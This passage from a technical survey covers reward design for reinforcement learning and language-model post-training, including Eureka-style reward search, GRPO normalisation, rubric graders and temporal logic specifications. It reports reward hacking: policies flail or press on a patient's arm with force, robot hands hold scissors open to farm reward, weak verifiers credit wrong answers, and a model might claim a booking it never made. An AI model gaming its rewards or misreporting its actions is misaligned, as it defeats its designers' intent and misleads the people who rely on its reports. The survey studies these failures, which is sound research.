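- equivalent: a reward learned in one environment transfers perfectly to the others
- similar: it transfers well between any two
- uniformly diverse: it transfers poorly between any two
- arbitrarily diverse: it transfers well between some and poorly between others.

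A simulated expert gave 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. In the equivalent sets, all the methods did about equally well, and copying the expert worked as well as learning a reward. As the sets became more diverse, methods that saw only one environment stopped improving, which Villin and colleagues attribute to the second term of the bound.

They then tested the results on 1,000 environments not on the list. The table gives the largest loss of return in any of these environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions.

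| Method | Trained on a uniformly diverse set | Trained on an arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Environments in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

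The reward learned in one environment did worse than behavioural cloning in both columns. In these tests, inferring a reward from a single environment gave no advantage over copying the expert in new environments, although transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward.

In the uniformly diverse sets, nearly all the improvement came from using several environments, and it hardly mattered how the software chose them. It visited them almost equally often anyway. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, rotating through the environments reduced the loss by only a fifth compared with using a single environment, while choosing them actively halved it. There the software mostly chose environments that resembled many others, plus one that resembled none.

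The theory doesn't obviously explain this advantage. The reward had 100 numbers, one for each state-action pair, and the list had only ten environments, so the condition under which active choice has the better bound probably didn't hold. The warm-up that the proof requires also made the results slightly worse. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may cover the missing reward changes early on without the warm-up.

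They also tried the method on sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares, randomly placed walls, and three possible goals with different rewards. Active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off all three goals but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. For the fork robot, a demonstration with the drawer locked could similarly show whether the owner cares about anything besides the delivery.

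These experiments are a much harder test of transfer than sticky cells or wind, but the software is given the dynamics of every environment. The simulated expert also follows the assumed formula exactly, with a known η, which a human expert won't do. Villin and colleagues prove that if the expert's behaviour fits a slightly wrong reward, the learned reward has roughly the same shortfall as the expert, however many demonstrations there are. The theory doesn't cover a perfectly consistent expert, who always takes the best action, because her choices don't show how much better one action is than another.

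All the environments in a set also share the same states and actions. The learned reward is a table with an entry for every square and move, so it can be used in a maze with different walls but not in a house with different rooms. To work in both houses, it would need features that they share, as would a reward written by hand. Villin and colleagues allow for such features in their theory, provided the reward is a weighted sum of them, but their experiments don't use any.

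The method saves the expert's time by using more computation. Each time it updates its reward estimate, it must recompute the best policy in every environment where the expert gave a demonstration. This is quick in a small maze with known dynamics but, as with He and Dragan's search, slow if each environment needs its own training run.

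## Finding a reward by repeated training runs, and what it costs

In a small maze with known dynamics, software can compute the best policy for a reward directly. In most realistic environments, a designer can find out what behavior a reward produces only by training a learner on it, so comparing fifty rewards takes fifty training runs. Littman and colleagues object that so much repeated learning in the target environment defeats much of the purpose of a system that learns by itself.

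The cost is a product of four numbers:

training steps = candidate rewards per round × rounds × steps per training run × environments

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example with ten candidates in each of five rounds and 1 million steps of training for each candidate. That makes 50 million steps for one task in one environment. A physical robot that takes ten actions a second would need 58 days of continuous practice. If a manufacturer ran a separate search in each of a thousand homes, the total would be 50 billion steps. (The last two figures are not in the paper.)

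People who tune rewards by hand try only a few, about four each in the Hungry Thirsty experiment. Software can try hundreds, with training runs done in parallel in a simulator. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much time and compute the search now takes and on what kind of reward it finds.

### The reward design problem

Researchers defined this search formally long before language models could write code. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward from what they call fitness, a score for everything the learner does over its lifetime. Fitness plays the part of the task metric. The best reward is the one that maximises

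the average of F(h) over environments drawn from a given distribution

where F is the fitness function and h is the history that a given learner produces when it learns from that reward in one of those environments. The best reward can therefore change with the learner, the fitness function or the range of environments.

Hungry Thirsty comes from this paper. In the original version, the agent lives for 75,000 steps without a restart, with food and water in randomly chosen corners. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which gives a hungry agent 0.04 less per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Only rewards that penalised thirst beat the best reward that ignored it, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. With some of the other rewards, the agent was thirsty far less often but didn't eat enough.

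The plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because of how the learner explores. Its estimate for every action starts near zero, so if hungry steps have a negative reward, actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it keeps trying new ones. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect. In the later experiments with 200-step runs and other learners, rewards equivalent to the task metric were among the best, so the best reward for the same task depended on the learner.

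Their second experiment shows that a useful reward can differ greatly from a statement of the task. The agent has to open boxes and eat the food inside before the food escapes. In one condition, no food appears for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gives a hungry agent −0.01 when a box has just opened and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore practises opening boxes while they are empty, and is ready when the food arrives.

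In this framework, the fitness function defines the task, and the designer searches for a reward that gets a particular learner to do it. This is close to Littman and colleagues' conclusion that rewards control behaviour well but specify it badly. It also narrows their objection, because a designer who can evaluate the same fitness function in every home already has an environment-independent specification and lacks only a reward that her learner can learn from. The remaining question is how much training it takes to find that reward.

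Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards for 75,000 steps each, which takes 243 million steps before any repeats in other environments or with other learning settings. They searched exhaustively because they were interested in the rewards, not in searching efficiently. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) instead evolves rewards as small programs, and lists distributions of environments among the problems where such a search might be particularly useful.

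### One round of Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use a language model, GPT-4, to propose the rewards. Each search goes as follows:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. Software trains a policy on each one that runs, and scores the policies with the task's fitness function.
3. The software keeps the best reward and summarises how each of its terms changed during training.
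4. The model uses this summary to write 16 revised rewards, and the process repeats for five rounds.

The summary matters because a score alone doesn't show why a reward failed. If one term never rises during training, for example, the model can rescale or replace it. For each environment, Ma and colleagues run five independent searches, which together train up to 400 policies.

*A Bird's-Eye View* reports one round of the search, with eight candidate rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the checks for coding errors, and each was used to train a policy for 1 million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. The software kept the best reward, and the model revised it for the next round. That reward had terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. The round took 8 million training steps, including 7 million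 on rewards that the search then discarded.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This figure seems to include ties, since they count 24 tasks where Eureka matched or beat the experts, all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. The learner's settings had been tuned earlier to make the human rewards work well, which should favour the humans. But Eureka chose among hundreds of candidate rewards using the same fitness function that decided the comparison.

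These results answer part of the objection. Nobody has to do the trial and error by hand, and the search often finds a better reward than an expert does. But it still needs hundreds of training runs, which is practical for Ma and colleagues because their simulator makes learning up to a thousand times faster.

### What further rounds add

Eureka led to many variants, which their designers tested on different tasks with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, to compare them on equal terms. It implements 14 published methods and compares six of them, including Eureka, on simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5, a recent language model, wrote all the rewards. Five of the six methods tried eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies.

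REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. CARD, which writes one reward per round, used about a tenth of the training steps. It did worse, but by less than the researchers expected given how few steps it used.

They also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

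- showing the language model the last four turns of its work
- giving it a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most reward.

Most of the other choices, including many of their own, had small or uncertain effects. Two new methods that combined a few simple choices came first and second overall.

Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and revisions mainly change the coefficients. To check, they measured how far each round's best reward was from the one supplied with the benchmark, using a distance that ignores shaping. A distance of 0 means both rewards make the same policies optimal, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the robot-arm tasks, Eureka's rewards started at about 0.2 and came no closer. Across four methods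 and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. The distance also hardly predicted how well the trained policy did.

This suggests that the search mostly makes a reward easier to learn from, without making it a better statement of the task. The evidence is indirect because the benchmark's own reward also contains shaping terms, so it is not a plain description of the task.

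Feedback helps with harder tasks. The researchers split a fixed budget of 16 candidates over different numbers of rounds. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks, but on three of the harder ones, a single round of 16 did worst. A designer might therefore get most of the benefit from one round on an easy task, but she wouldn't know in advance which tasks are easy.

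### High scores for strange behaviour

The search can only be as good as the score it uses to choose a reward. In HumanoidBench, one of the four sets of tasks in BIRD, a simulated humanoid robot must walk or crawl. The researchers rated videos of 67 trained policies. Nine of these policies earned more than 75% of the score that counts as success, but the raters judged the movement in all nine unnatural, with some robots flailing wildly.

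The learner was not the only cause. The researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned comparable scores. The benchmark's score therefore doesn't reliably measure walking or crawling. In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

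The study had only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, and they agreed less about whether a movement was natural than about whether the robot had completed the task. These limits matter little for the humanoid, where 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, but more for the robot arms, where the raters were often unsure. Not every high score was misleading. Of the 75 videos in which the raters thought the robot had largely completed its task, they judged 11 very unnatural.

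Some methods replace the benchmark score with ratings from a model that can read images. For poor and middling policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters' were. For high-scoring policies, the model's average error nearly doubled to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. Some of the model's error could come from flaws in the benchmark, since a low rating for backward hopping is correct even if the benchmark score is high. But the model's ratings were also further from the benchmark score than the human ratings were, and they were least reliable for the high-scoring policies, from which the search has to choose the best.

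Video also doesn't show how hard a tool presses on an arm, so a person or model judging it would need force readings. For the fork robot, the designer can easily check the walls for scuffs, but no simple measurement shows whether the robot frightened the cat. If the designer leaves the cat's fear out of the score, more searching won't add it to the reward.

### Writing a reward without refining it by trial

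*Causal Reward World Models* tries to do most of the training runs in advance. It responds to a problem with earlier methods, which often include reward terms that sound relevant but don't help. In a task where two robot hands must open a pair of scissors, a language model rewarded them for holding the scissors open. The hands learned to keep the scissors slightly open and collect that reward at every step. The language model had overlooked how reward adds up over time, the same mistake that kept agents at the water in Hungry Thirsty. In another task, a reward for the speed at which a pot rises gave such a noisy signal that the hands learned nothing.

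The paper also reports failure rates for URDP, a later method that tunes the weights more efficiently. Of its rewards, 12.6% gave no useful learning signal and 4.7% let the agent earn high reward while failing the task. Both rates are roughly half of Eureka's.

The proposed method trains policies on many reward functions with different weights and records which terms affect success. It summarises the results as a graph of causes, such as contact force or object position. For a new task, a language model reads the graph, leaves out any term with no path to success, and writes the reward without feedback from training.

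The researchers built the graph from 14 tasks and tested it on six others, where the average success rate was 0.85. When they replaced the graph with one that the language model generated from the task description, the average fell to 0.09, so the earlier training runs supplied information that the generated graph lacked. On two of the harder tasks, the rewards did better than Eureka's and about as well as URDP's.

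But the method mostly shifts computation to building the graph instead of eliminating it. Building the graph took 4,200 training runs, or about 50 hours on eight processors. Each further round of Eureka takes about an hour on the same hardware, and Eureka needed four such rounds per task. Compared with Eureka, the graph therefore saves time overall only after about 13 new tasks. It takes more tasks to save time compared with URDP, which needed one to four rounds. For each new task, the language model still writes 16 candidate rewards, and someone has to train policies to find out which work.

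| Method | Policies trained | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, *Eureka* | up to 400 | a reward for one task in one simulator |
| Most methods in *A Bird's-Eye View* | 40 | a reward for one task in one simulator |
| *Causal Reward World Models* | 4,200 | a graph for writing rewards for similar tasks |

A graph also covers only the physical quantities in its data. It can help with a new combination of position and contact force. But if a task depends on other quantities, such as fluid dynamics or how a soft object deforms, someone has to add them and collect more training data first.

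### Training in simulation for a real robot

All these counts are for training in a simulator. On a real robot, testing the eight rewards for pressing a button would require eight periods of practice, including one for the reward that never led to success. A policy that flails or presses with 3 kilonewtons could also break something before its reward has been evaluated.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *DrEureka* by training entirely in simulation and moving only the finished policy to the robot. They point out that Eureka implicitly treats the simulator as the target environment. This is a problem for a physical robot because a policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors, so the search favours rewards without safety terms. They therefore ask the language model to include terms for smooth and stable movement from the start, since adding them later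 could upset the balance of the reward and make the robot too cautious.

The next step prepares the policy for physics that the simulator gets slightly wrong. The software changes one quantity at a time, such as friction or mass, and finds the range over which the first policy still works. The language model then chooses which quantities to vary and how far, within those ranges. New policies train on the same reward while the physics varies, then run on the real robot without further learning.

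A four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster and 20% further on real terrain than one trained with a reward and physics settings designed by people. With the best policy, a robot hand rotated a cube nearly four times as many times as it did with the human-designed version in the same period. The four-legged robot also learned to balance on a yoga ball for minutes, a task for which no earlier settings existed.

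This is a strong reply to the claim that tuning requires repeated learning in the target environment, because no learning happens there. Ma and colleagues still test several finished policies on the real robot, since the candidate policies train under different physics and their simulated scores aren't comparable.

The transfer tests are weaker evidence that the reward is environment-independent, because they test whether a policy transfers, not whether the same reward would teach a new policy in a new place. The reward stays fixed while friction and mass vary, but the ranges were chosen to suit it. The paper warns that if friction varies too widely, the simulator may include values at which the robot can't learn from that reward.

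The approach also needs a simulator close enough to the target environment. Manufacturers have good models of their robots and can easily vary the friction of a simulated floor. But a thousand homes also differ in their furniture, doorways and pets, so the manufacturer would have to simulate a wide range of floor plans or build a model of each home.

### Using a reward in another environment

If the manufacturer had a simulator for every home, it might be able to afford a thousand separate searches. The 93 searches on the humanoid tasks in BIRD took about 2,200 hours of processor time, or roughly one day each on a single high-end processor. A day of computing per home is probably cheaper than a visit from an engineer. But the manufacturer would have to notice whenever a family moved its furniture in a way that made the old reward invalid, and then repeat the search.

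A reward that carried over would avoid all this, but few direct tests exist. *Causal Reward World Models* applies its graph to single-arm robots in a different physics simulator and reports success rates between 0.64 and 0.89 on three tasks. However, the language model writes a new reward for each task, so the test shows that knowledge about useful reward terms can transfer, not that one unchanged reward can. The paper also tests its rewards on recordings of a person steering a real robot. The rewards scored a successful recording above a failed one about 96% of the time, but no policy was trained with them on the real robot.

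Eureka's search has no reason to prefer a reward that works elsewhere. Singh and colleagues define the best reward over a distribution of environments, whereas Ma and colleagues use a version of the problem with only one. Suppose software tries ten penalties for the fork robot, from 0.1 to 1.0, in the house where the clean detour takes six steps. It scores them by the share of clean deliveries, and the eight penalties from 0.3 upwards all get 100%. In the house with the twelve-step detour, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 fail. If the software picks one of the eight at random, it has a three in eight chance of choosing a penalty that doesn't carry over. (This example and the calculations below are not in the papers.)

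If the software tests every penalty in both houses, only the five penalties of 0.6 or more get full marks. This doubles the training needed for the search, but the manufacturer runs the search only once. If the search takes 50 million steps per home, searching over 20 sample homes would take 1 billion steps, and training one policy in each of a thousand homes would take another billion. Running a separate search in each of the thousand homes would take 50 billion.

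An environment-independent specification has to work in every home, so the score should be the result in the worst home, not the average that Singh and colleagues use. A reward that always succeeds in 19 homes and always fails in the twentieth averages 95%, which beats a reward that succeeds 90% of the time in all 20.

More searching doesn't help if none of the available rewards is valid. In the slip example at p = 0.3, no penalty makes a₂ optimal, however many the software tries. A language model that writes its own code might add a bonus for stepping onto the wet floor. That reward would get a perfect score in the search, but it would suit only one floor plan, as would a bonus for entering the detour.

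Singh and colleagues searched for a Hungry Thirsty reward across several environments, with food and water in different corners. The best reward they found makes the trip to the food worthwhile at every distance on their grid, where the longest is 16 steps. More than half of the experts who later wrote rewards for the task failed to do this for the layouts they were given. But the reward still gives a hungry agent 0.04 more per step when it isn't thirsty than when it is. If we account for the agent getting thirsty on the way, the trip stops being worthwhile at about 25 steps, so in a larger room the agent would stay at the water and the designer would have to search again.

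## Language-model training with a separate grader for each environment

Developers of language models mostly build a separate grader for each environment and train a single model on all the environments together, rather than looking for one reward that suits every environment.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The environment supplies a question and sometimes tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. When the model has finished, a grader, also called a verifier, scores the result. *ReSyn* (2026) writes this as

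rᵢ = V(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the model's i-th attempt at a question and V is the verifier for that question, which returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers in this field usually count the grader as part of the environment, so adding an environment also means stating a new task.

### What the graders check

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a 106-billion-parameter model. A label on each question routes it to the right grader.

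| Environment | Questions | How the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | compares the final answer with a reference answer; a language model rechecks answers marked wrong |
| Programming | 8,600 | runs the program on up to 15 test cases |
| Logic puzzles | 11,600 | applies a checker written for each of 29 kinds of puzzle |
| Web search | 2,200 | gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one |
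| Software repair | problems from GitHub projects | runs the project's tests to see whether the right ones now pass |

Other developers work in a similar way. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports training on 21 environments at once, after training on a single environment had made the model much worse at other tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines graders that give 0 or 1, such as those for programs, with graders that give any value in a range, such as those for following an object through a video.

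In most of these environments the task is to get the right answer, but each grader checks this differently, and many questions need their own reference answer or test cases. The rewards need less retuning than the fork robot's did, because a reward of 1 for passing the tests doesn't depend on how long it takes to reach the solution. The main work is instead building the graders. For open-ended research problems, *Apodex Discovery* (2026) reports that building a faithful environment with a trustworthy verifier is at least as hard as the task itself.

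Many graders are also poor specifications of their task. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used a language model to audit three collections of environments in which a model works at the command line. Even in the cleanest collection, only 35.8% of the environments had no fault, and 40.4% had a verifier that was too weak. Such a verifier might check the form of the output but not its content, and so give a wrong answer the same reward as a right one.

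A model can also keep improving in its training environments without improving elsewhere. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes training on 1,516 environments, each with its own verifier. The model's pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps and then stopped improving, while its reward in the training environments kept rising.

### What normalising does to units

Graders built by different people may use different scales. A widely used training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) removes these differences. The model makes several attempts at each question, often 16, and the software converts each attempt's reward into an advantage:

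advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose half the attempts succeed. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If success earns 100 instead, the mean and standard deviation are both 50, and the advantages are still +1 and −1.

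This is useful when the scale is arbitrary. But if a designer gives a reward of 100 for a correct drug dose and 1 for a correct crossword answer because doses matter more, the training is the same as if both rewards were 1.

If a model could learn every task perfectly, its training wouldn't need to weight the tasks by importance, because its best answer to one question doesn't limit its answer to another. The fork robot, by contrast, has to trade off a scuff against a delivery within the same run. But real models have limited capacity and training time, and the losses from training on a single environment suggest that tasks compete for both.

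Other choices then determine how much each environment and question counts. One is the share of questions from each environment. In one stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, each batch was 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% programming. Another is the division by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, even if nobody decided that those questions matter more. With groups of 16, a small gain in success on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time counts about 1.5 times as much as the same gain on one that it gets right half the time. (This calculation is not in the papers.)

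Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the spread. The advantages in the example are then ±0.5 for one scale and ±50 for the other, so the arbitrary choice of units affects training again. *OneThinker* (2025) describes this dilemma and divides instead by a running average of the spread for each task. This stops a task from dominating just because its grader uses large numbers, but it also cancels a factor of 100 that the designer intended.

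*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) sets priorities outside the reward by giving more weight to tasks on which the model is doing badly. It measures performance with the original rewards because the normalised ones can be misleading. But comparing original rewards across tasks makes sense only if they use the same scale, such as the proportion of correct answers.

Tasks with equal advantages don't necessarily influence the model equally. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* that some tasks change the model much more than others without producing larger improvements. Differences in rewards or advantages did not explain the imbalance.

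A designer can also set an advantage directly after the rewards are normalised, but then has to choose the number, as with the fork robot's penalty for a scuff. In training on video questions, the *Nemotron 3.5* developers set the advantage to −5 whenever the model failed to mark off its reasoning properly. With 16 attempts per question, normalised rewards can't fall below about −3.9, so this penalty is stronger than any the grader could give.

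### Adding correctness and brevity

Normalising removes a scale that all the attempts at a question share, but two kinds of reward for the same attempt still need to be compared. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a short answer earns another 1, and the model makes four attempts. The table compares two methods: adding the rewards and then normalising the sum, and normalising each reward before adding them.

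| Attempt | Total reward | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong but short (two attempts) | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

If the software adds the two rewards before normalising, it encourages a wrong short answer as strongly as the only correct one. If the designer makes correctness worth 10, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.72 and the wrong short ones −0.49. The ratio between the two rewards therefore still affects the advantages after normalising, and the designer has to choose it.

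The last column follows the method of Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *GDPO*, but omits its final rescaling across the whole batch. They argue that adding the rewards before normalising them discards information. With two attempts per question, for example, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the attempts in the second pair differ in both rewards. Normalising each reward separately gives different advantages in the two cases.

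It also changes the trade-off, because it favours whichever success is rarer. If two of the four attempts had been correct but long, one wrong but short, and one wrong and long, the wrong short answer would have had the higher advantage, by 0.73 to 0.42. The rate of exchange between correctness and brevity therefore depends on how difficult the model currently finds each question. (The four-attempt examples are not in the paper.)

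Liu and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They also tried a conditional version that gives the length reward only if the answer is correct. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
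| GRPO, separate brevity reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate brevity reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, brevity counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, brevity counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO in both versions, though the two differed little in accuracy on an easier set of problems. Changing the reward mattered about as much as changing the method. With the separate brevity reward, both methods made the model less accurate on AIME.

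Reducing the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected the share of long answers, but reducing it to 0.25 clearly raised the share. Liu and colleagues attribute this to brevity being easier than correctness, since a model learns to be brief much sooner than it learns to be right.

The form of the reward may be a further reason, though the paper doesn't mention it. Suppose a long answer is correct with probability p and a short one with probability q. If brevity has weight w, the long answer earns p on average and the short one q + w. With w = 1, the short answer always earns at least as much, even if it is always wrong. With w = 0.5, it earns at least as much unless its accuracy is more than 50 percentage points lower, which can't happen when the long answer is correct less than half the time. Long answers earn more on many questions only at lower weights.

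In the conditional version, the short answer earns q(1 + w). With w = 1, it is better whenever q is more than half of p, so a short answer with no chance of being correct no longer wins. But a short answer with 41% accuracy would still earn more than a long one with 80%. The video training in *Nemotron 3.5* used a much smaller incentive, reducing a correct answer's reward by at most 5% for length. A shorter answer is then worthwhile only if it keeps at least 95% of the longer one's chance of success. As with the driving rewards, designers can calculate the indifference point of each of these rewards before training.

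### One grader for many domains

A grader that worked in every domain would spare developers building a new one for each. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tried this with questions that have a written reference answer. Simple rules often can't check such answers, because only 60.3% of the mathematics problems the researchers examined, and 45.4% of the questions from a wider range of subjects, had a single-term numerical answer.

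They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to decide whether a response matches the reference answer. This grader learned from 160,000 judgements that a model ten times larger had made on school mathematics and college exam questions. They then used the grader on two datasets it had not seen, NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct, training a new model on 30,000 questions from each and testing it on 5,000 others.

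| Grader used in training | NaturalReasoning | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for the reference answer in the response | 29.4% | 33.9% |
| Trained grader | 39.8% | 44.0% |

This is close to a direct test of an environment-independent specification, because the grader stayed the same while new models learned from it in new domains. The rule is a weak baseline because it gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. On the original exam questions, the scores of models trained with the rule fell from 26.2% with 20,000 training questions to 16.9% with 100,000. The larger model used to train the grader also marked the final tests, so the tests would not reveal any mistakes the two share. In the original domains, the larger model's marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

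The grader is general only because the information specific to each question is in a reference answer, which someone has to supply. The grader checks whether the model's answer matches it.

### Rubrics and written principles

Many questions have no single correct answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model, called the judge, applies to each response. One version of the reward is

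reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding common mistakes have 0.9.

These weights bring back the problem of units. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important criterion, and one optional criterion, with a total weight of 3. A response that misses only one essential criterion scores 2/3, the same as a response that misses both the important and the optional criteria. Yet under the instructions for writing the medical rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid. As in the driving rewards, adding up the scores lets other merits make up for a failed requirement. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, so the judge decided how to weigh the criteria.

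They also tested four general criteria that were the same for every question: the response should be correct, complete, concise and helpful. Models trained on these criteria did worse than those trained on rubrics written for each question, because the general criteria missed what each question required. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found the same for research reports, where rubrics generated for each query produced better results than general ones written by people.

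Another experiment shows how much the specific information adds. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 medical questions and tested them on 1,000 others, using criteria written by doctors.

| What the judge used during training | Score |
|---|---|
| the question and the response | 23.9% |
| also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
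| a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The first row shows the most general specification, since a request to rate a response from 1 to 10 can stay the same in any domain, but it led to the lowest score. The test favours rubrics because it also marks each response against criteria for that question. Multiple-choice science questions aren't marked this way, and rubrics still did better on them than a plain rating, but by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with 31% in medicine.

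### Where the dependence goes

An instruction such as "deliver the fork without damaging the house" can stay the same in every home, but something has to decide whether a faint line on the wallpaper counts as damage. The instruction can still be an environment-independent specification. Ending the run at the first bad state also required a way to recognise bad states. In Littman and colleagues' analogy, a program also needs an interpreter, and it is portable if different interpreters give it the same meaning.

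Training with the same text but a different judge can change the result, although the differences are modest. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with four different judges. The final scores ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and from 22.0% to 25.4% with plain ratings. The smallest judge gained most from the rubrics, at 4.7 percentage points. Su and colleagues saw a similar effect before they trained their own grader. Models that learned mathematics from an untrained grader with 7 billion parameters reached 58.8%, compared with 62.7% for models that learned from an untrained grader with 72 billion.

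The criteria that require the least judgment also tend to be the least useful for other questions. One of the science rubrics requires the response to state that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Almost any judge could check this, but the criterion is useless for another question. "Concise" applies to every question, but the judge has to decide how long an answer about a drug dose or the causes of a war should be. Longer sets of principles, such as the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, can settle more cases in advance, but a reader still has to apply them to each new case.

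One could instead count the judge as part of the specification. The text and the judge can then stay the same in every domain, but the judgements still have to be right in each one. A designer can't work out the judge's trade-offs from the text, as she could with a penalty of 0.3, but she can measure them. Gunjal and colleagues showed judges about 3,000 pairs of medical answers, each pairing an answer that clinicians had approved with a deliberately worsened copy. Judges of every size tested picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric. This is weak evidence of how the same judges would do in law or engineering, so each new domain needs its own pairs and someone who knows which answer is better. Some of the work for each domain therefore moves from writing rewards to checking the judge.

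Developers use model judges mainly where rules don't work well enough. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible because they are more reliable, and a trained model for free-form answers. Senghaas and colleagues added a model to their mathematics grader because the rules rejected too many correct answers.

When a model acts through tools, the judge also needs to see what happened, because the model might write that it has booked a room when it hasn't. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) studies graders for such tasks, where the criteria cover files and the effects of tool calls. It finds evidence that access to the environment helps when a criterion depends on something only the tools can reveal. A judge for hotel bookings needs access to the booking system, and one for software repair needs access to the code. Even if the rubric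 and the judge stay the same, someone has to connect the judge to each environment.

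## Temporal logic as an alternative way to state the task

Littman and colleagues propose stating tasks in a formal language, so that software can check whether a run meets the specification. The designer writes down which facts should become true and in what order, without giving any of them a value. Someone still has to decide when a label (a true-or-false fact about a state, such as "fork in drawer") applies, but the rest of the specification has a fixed meaning. A rubric criterion such as "concise", by contrast, means little until a judge applies it to a particular answer.

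Their language is a variant of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences. Engineers first used LTL to verify the behaviour of computer systems.

### Avoiding b until g

An LTL formula combines labels using "not", "and" and "or", along with four temporal operators:

- *next* g: g is true at the next step
- *eventually* g: g is true now or at some later step
- *always* g: g is true now and at every later step
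- a *until* g: g becomes true at some point, and a stays true until then.

Many standard reinforcement-learning tasks can be written as short formulas in this language. A cart balancing a pole must always avoid dropping it. A taxi must eventually pick up its passenger and then eventually deliver her. A pendulum that has to swing up and stay up must be "eventually always upright".

The task in the slip example is "not b until g". Given a formula, the best policy is the one most likely to produce a run that satisfies it. The probability of satisfying this formula is 0 for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂, so a₂ is the better choice for every p below 1, including the values for which no single penalty worked.

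The formula also works in the fork robot's houses. For "avoid scuffs until the fork is in the drawer", the narrow passage scores 0 and a clean detour scores 1, whether it takes six steps or twelve. If the detour is slippery enough to cause a scuff half the time, it scores 0.5, which is still higher than the score for the passage or for standing still.

### A gripper that slips once in a million steps

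Suppose the robot must hold a vase forever and can use either of two grippers. One never slips, and the other slips on average once in a million steps. Under the formula "always hold the vase", the first gripper scores 1 and the second scores 0, because the second is certain to slip at some point in an endless run.

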